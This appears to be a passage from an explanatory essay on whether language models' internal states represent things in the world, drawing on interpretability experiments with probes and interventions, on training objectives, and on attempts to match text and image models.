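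In a related experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed models a few examples that paired direction words with positions in a grid made of text characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the largest model, GPT-3, could then apply direction words it had not seen paired, even when the whole grid had been rotated. A few pairings and the relations among the words were enough to place the rest. However, because the grid was itself made of text, the pairings connected words with other characters and not with actual directions in the world.

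Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months as points on another. They gave the models problems such as working out which day is two days after Monday. When the researchers moved the internal state for "Monday" to a different place on the circle, the answer tended to change to match. These models seem to use the circle to calculate, like the robot that counts places round its ring.

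The models may have learned only the layout of the text, rather than the layout of the world or the calendar. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the locations of American cities from how their names were distributed in newspapers, without using a modern neural network. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this kind of regularity produces a circle in a simple type of word model. The text has this regularity because the year is a cycle, so we can't tell from a circle in a model whether its states represent months or patterns in the use of their names.

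### Two tests for a structural correspondence

Williams proposes deciding such cases by asking whether the model exploits the correspondence. He turns Shea's conditions for exploitation into two questions, the first of which is whether the model's processing is *causally sensitive* to the relations among its states.

Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in a 2024 experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models a question and answer about the capital of France, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Partway through the network, the state favoured the answer "Poland". Certain layers then added a vector *c*, after which it favoured "Warsaw":

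*h*(Poland) + *c* ≈ *h*(Warsaw).

When the researchers added this *c* while the network was processing other countries, the network often produced the capital, such as "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". In other cases the right capital moved up the list of likely answers but not to the top, and in 37 per cent of cases adding *c* had no effect. The method failed less often for some other relations, such as between a verb and its past tense.

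The relation between countries and capitals has some effect inside these models, but a single vector is far from the whole mechanism. Williams suggests that a model might find *c* by comparing its states for France and Paris, then apply the same step to Poland. The model would then be sensitive to the relation itself, but he calls this suggestion speculative, and the experiment doesn't show where *c* comes from.

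Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did a similar experiment on a commercial model in 2025. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced its internal states for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The result is good evidence that the model used an intermediate state for Texas, but the experiment didn't test whether that state's distance or direction from other states had any effect.

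Williams's second question is whether the correspondence is *relevant to success*, as the match between ring and headings was for the robot that counted places. To apply this test to a language model, we have to know what counts as success for the model.

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and nearly everyone still writes "Warsaw". A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is still correct if the task is to produce the most likely next token.

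Williams looks to the model's training to decide between these tasks, as Shea looks to the processes that stabilized an animal's behaviour. In pre-training, the network incurs a penalty for each token,

penalty = −ln *P*(the token that actually came next),

and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If the text continues with "Warsaw", a model that gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.05 incurs a penalty of about 3. The location of Poland's government makes no difference to these figures except through what people write. On this account, the pre-trained model makes no mistake about Kraków, because it never had the task of naming capitals.

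Training on human ratings can change a language model's task. A person who knows the capital of Poland prefers the answer "Warsaw" to "Gdańsk" because it is true. Usually, a second network learns to imitate such preferences and scores the model's answers, so the truth of an answer helps explain why training reinforced it. If Poland moved its capital, a model trained this way would be making a mistake by answering "Warsaw", even though its internal states may be almost the same as the pre-trained model's.

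Williams's distinction is plausible, but it brings back the problem of which link in the causal chain a state represents. Training directly rewards answers that raters accept, and truth helps only because raters tend to recognize it. If most raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". A defender can reply that different raters, using different sources, have little in common except the facts they are trying to get right. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and the defence is stronger there than for capitals because nobody's opinion decides a particular case.

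A model's overall task doesn't determine what its internal states represent. Williams imagines a model that has only been pre-trained continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a state that corresponds to a country's real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth, because a wrong answer is more likely in that text. It would be using a correspondence with the world to predict words.

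Testing whether any model does this requires a case where the world and the text differ. For instance, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's states to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs of words, and see which change improves its performance more. They would have to measure performance by how probable the answers are for a pre-trained model, and by how accurate they are for a model trained on ratings.

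Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment in 2023. They used a probe to find the directions in two pre-trained models' activity that correlated with latitude and longitude. When they pushed the state for a city away from its true coordinates, the models got much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the state towards the true coordinates helped only a little. The map-like structure therefore affects the answers. But Williams notes that the team scored the answers for truth, which the models had not been trained for, and never tested the rival correspondence with patterns of words.

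### Matching words and pictures without a dictionary

If structure fixed reference almost completely, researchers should be able to line up a model trained on text with one trained on images without being told which word goes with which picture. If "cat", "dog" and "lorry" were three different distances apart in the text model, and three unlabelled groups of pictures were the same distances apart in the image model, only one pairing would fit, as with Lyre's triangle of unequal sides.

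Real distances never agree this neatly, so researchers look for the pairing π that makes the total mismatch

Σ [*d*<sub>text</sub>(*i*, *j*) − *d*<sub>image</sub>(π(*i*), π(*j*))]<sup>2</sup>

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs of items. With ten categories there are already 3,628,800 pairings to consider. Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried this in 2025 with many combinations of vision and language models. They could often match small sets of categories, especially when they chose sets whose distances made a good match likely. They also built an image classifier in this way without any labelled pictures. It did better than chance, but they presented it only as a proof of concept.

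Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale but mostly on an easier problem, matching encodings of text with other encodings of text. Their method learned to translate one model's encodings into another's without being given any text encoded by both. In the best cases it correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled items. This shows that two encodings can share a lot of detailed structure, but both models had learned from human writing.

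Optimism about matching words with pictures owes much to the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as models grow, their internal geometries converge on a single representation of reality, whether they learn from text or images. As evidence, they compared models on about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then calculated the fraction of items on both lists. Larger and better language models tended to score higher, but the best score was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models share some structure, but most of the neighbours differ.

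Critics have since questioned both the method and the size of the effect. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) argue that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Items still had some of the same neighbours in different models, but the distances between items did not match, and a method that compares distances needs them to match. Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) report that the overlap in neighbours also falls when the collection of items being compared grows from a thousand to millions. This may be because a spaniel's nearest neighbour among a thousand pictures can be any other dog, but among millions it has to be a very similar spaniel, and a caption rarely contains enough detail to pick it out.

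At present, then, the shared structure is enough to separate cats from lorries in a short list, but probably not to identify one item among millions. The experiments also start with more than structure, because someone has already chosen ten categories that both models cover, much as the visitor assumed that the robot's units stood for headings. Even a perfect match would only connect one model's internal states with another's. It would make the word "cat" refer to cats only if something else, such as a camera and the right kind of training, had already made the image model's states about cats.

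### What a probe can show

Much of the evidence in these debates comes from probes like Gurnee and Tegmark's. A successful probe shows that a model's activity carries information about something, such as latitude, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers also alter the activity and look for a change in the output.

Millière and Buckner also explain how to look for errors, using grammatical number as their example. A model continuing "The key to the cabinets" should produce "is", because the subject is singular. Suppose it produces "are" instead. Researchers can check whether a probe reads the state as *plural* in this case. If so, they can shift the state towards *singular* without changing anything else and see whether the model now produces "is". If it does, that is good evidence that the model had represented the subject as plural and that this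 caused the mistake.

The procedure assumes that the state is supposed to track the number of the subject. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, a 2025 dialogue between John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, raises this difficulty for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Suppose a state is active for 95 per cent of texts about dogs and also for a few about wolves. A researcher could interpret it as a dog detector that sometimes makes mistakes, or as a state that represents "a dog, except in these texts, or a wolf in those" and is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, because both readings fit the data and correlation alone can't decide between them.

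Altering the state doesn't settle what it represents. If activating it makes the model write about barking and leads, that is evidence that the state represents dogs, but the model might write the same things after mistaking a wolf for a dog. The researcher needs a reason to count some of the cases as errors. Labelling the examples in advance, as researchers usually do, doesn't provide one, because the researcher has then already assumed an answer.

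More varied tests can at least show that a label is wrong. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. The probes did well on the kind of statements they were trained on, but worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had probably detected a feature that merely accompanied truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence like those in an encyclopedia.

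No number of such tests can rule out every either-or interpretation of what a state represents, so something other than the probe must set the standard of correctness. Training history can provide this standard for grammatical number, because pre-training penalized verbs that did not agree with their subjects. For a state that supposedly represents the capital of Poland, the standard set by training history depends on whether developers trained the model only to continue text or also to satisfy people who cared whether its answers were true.
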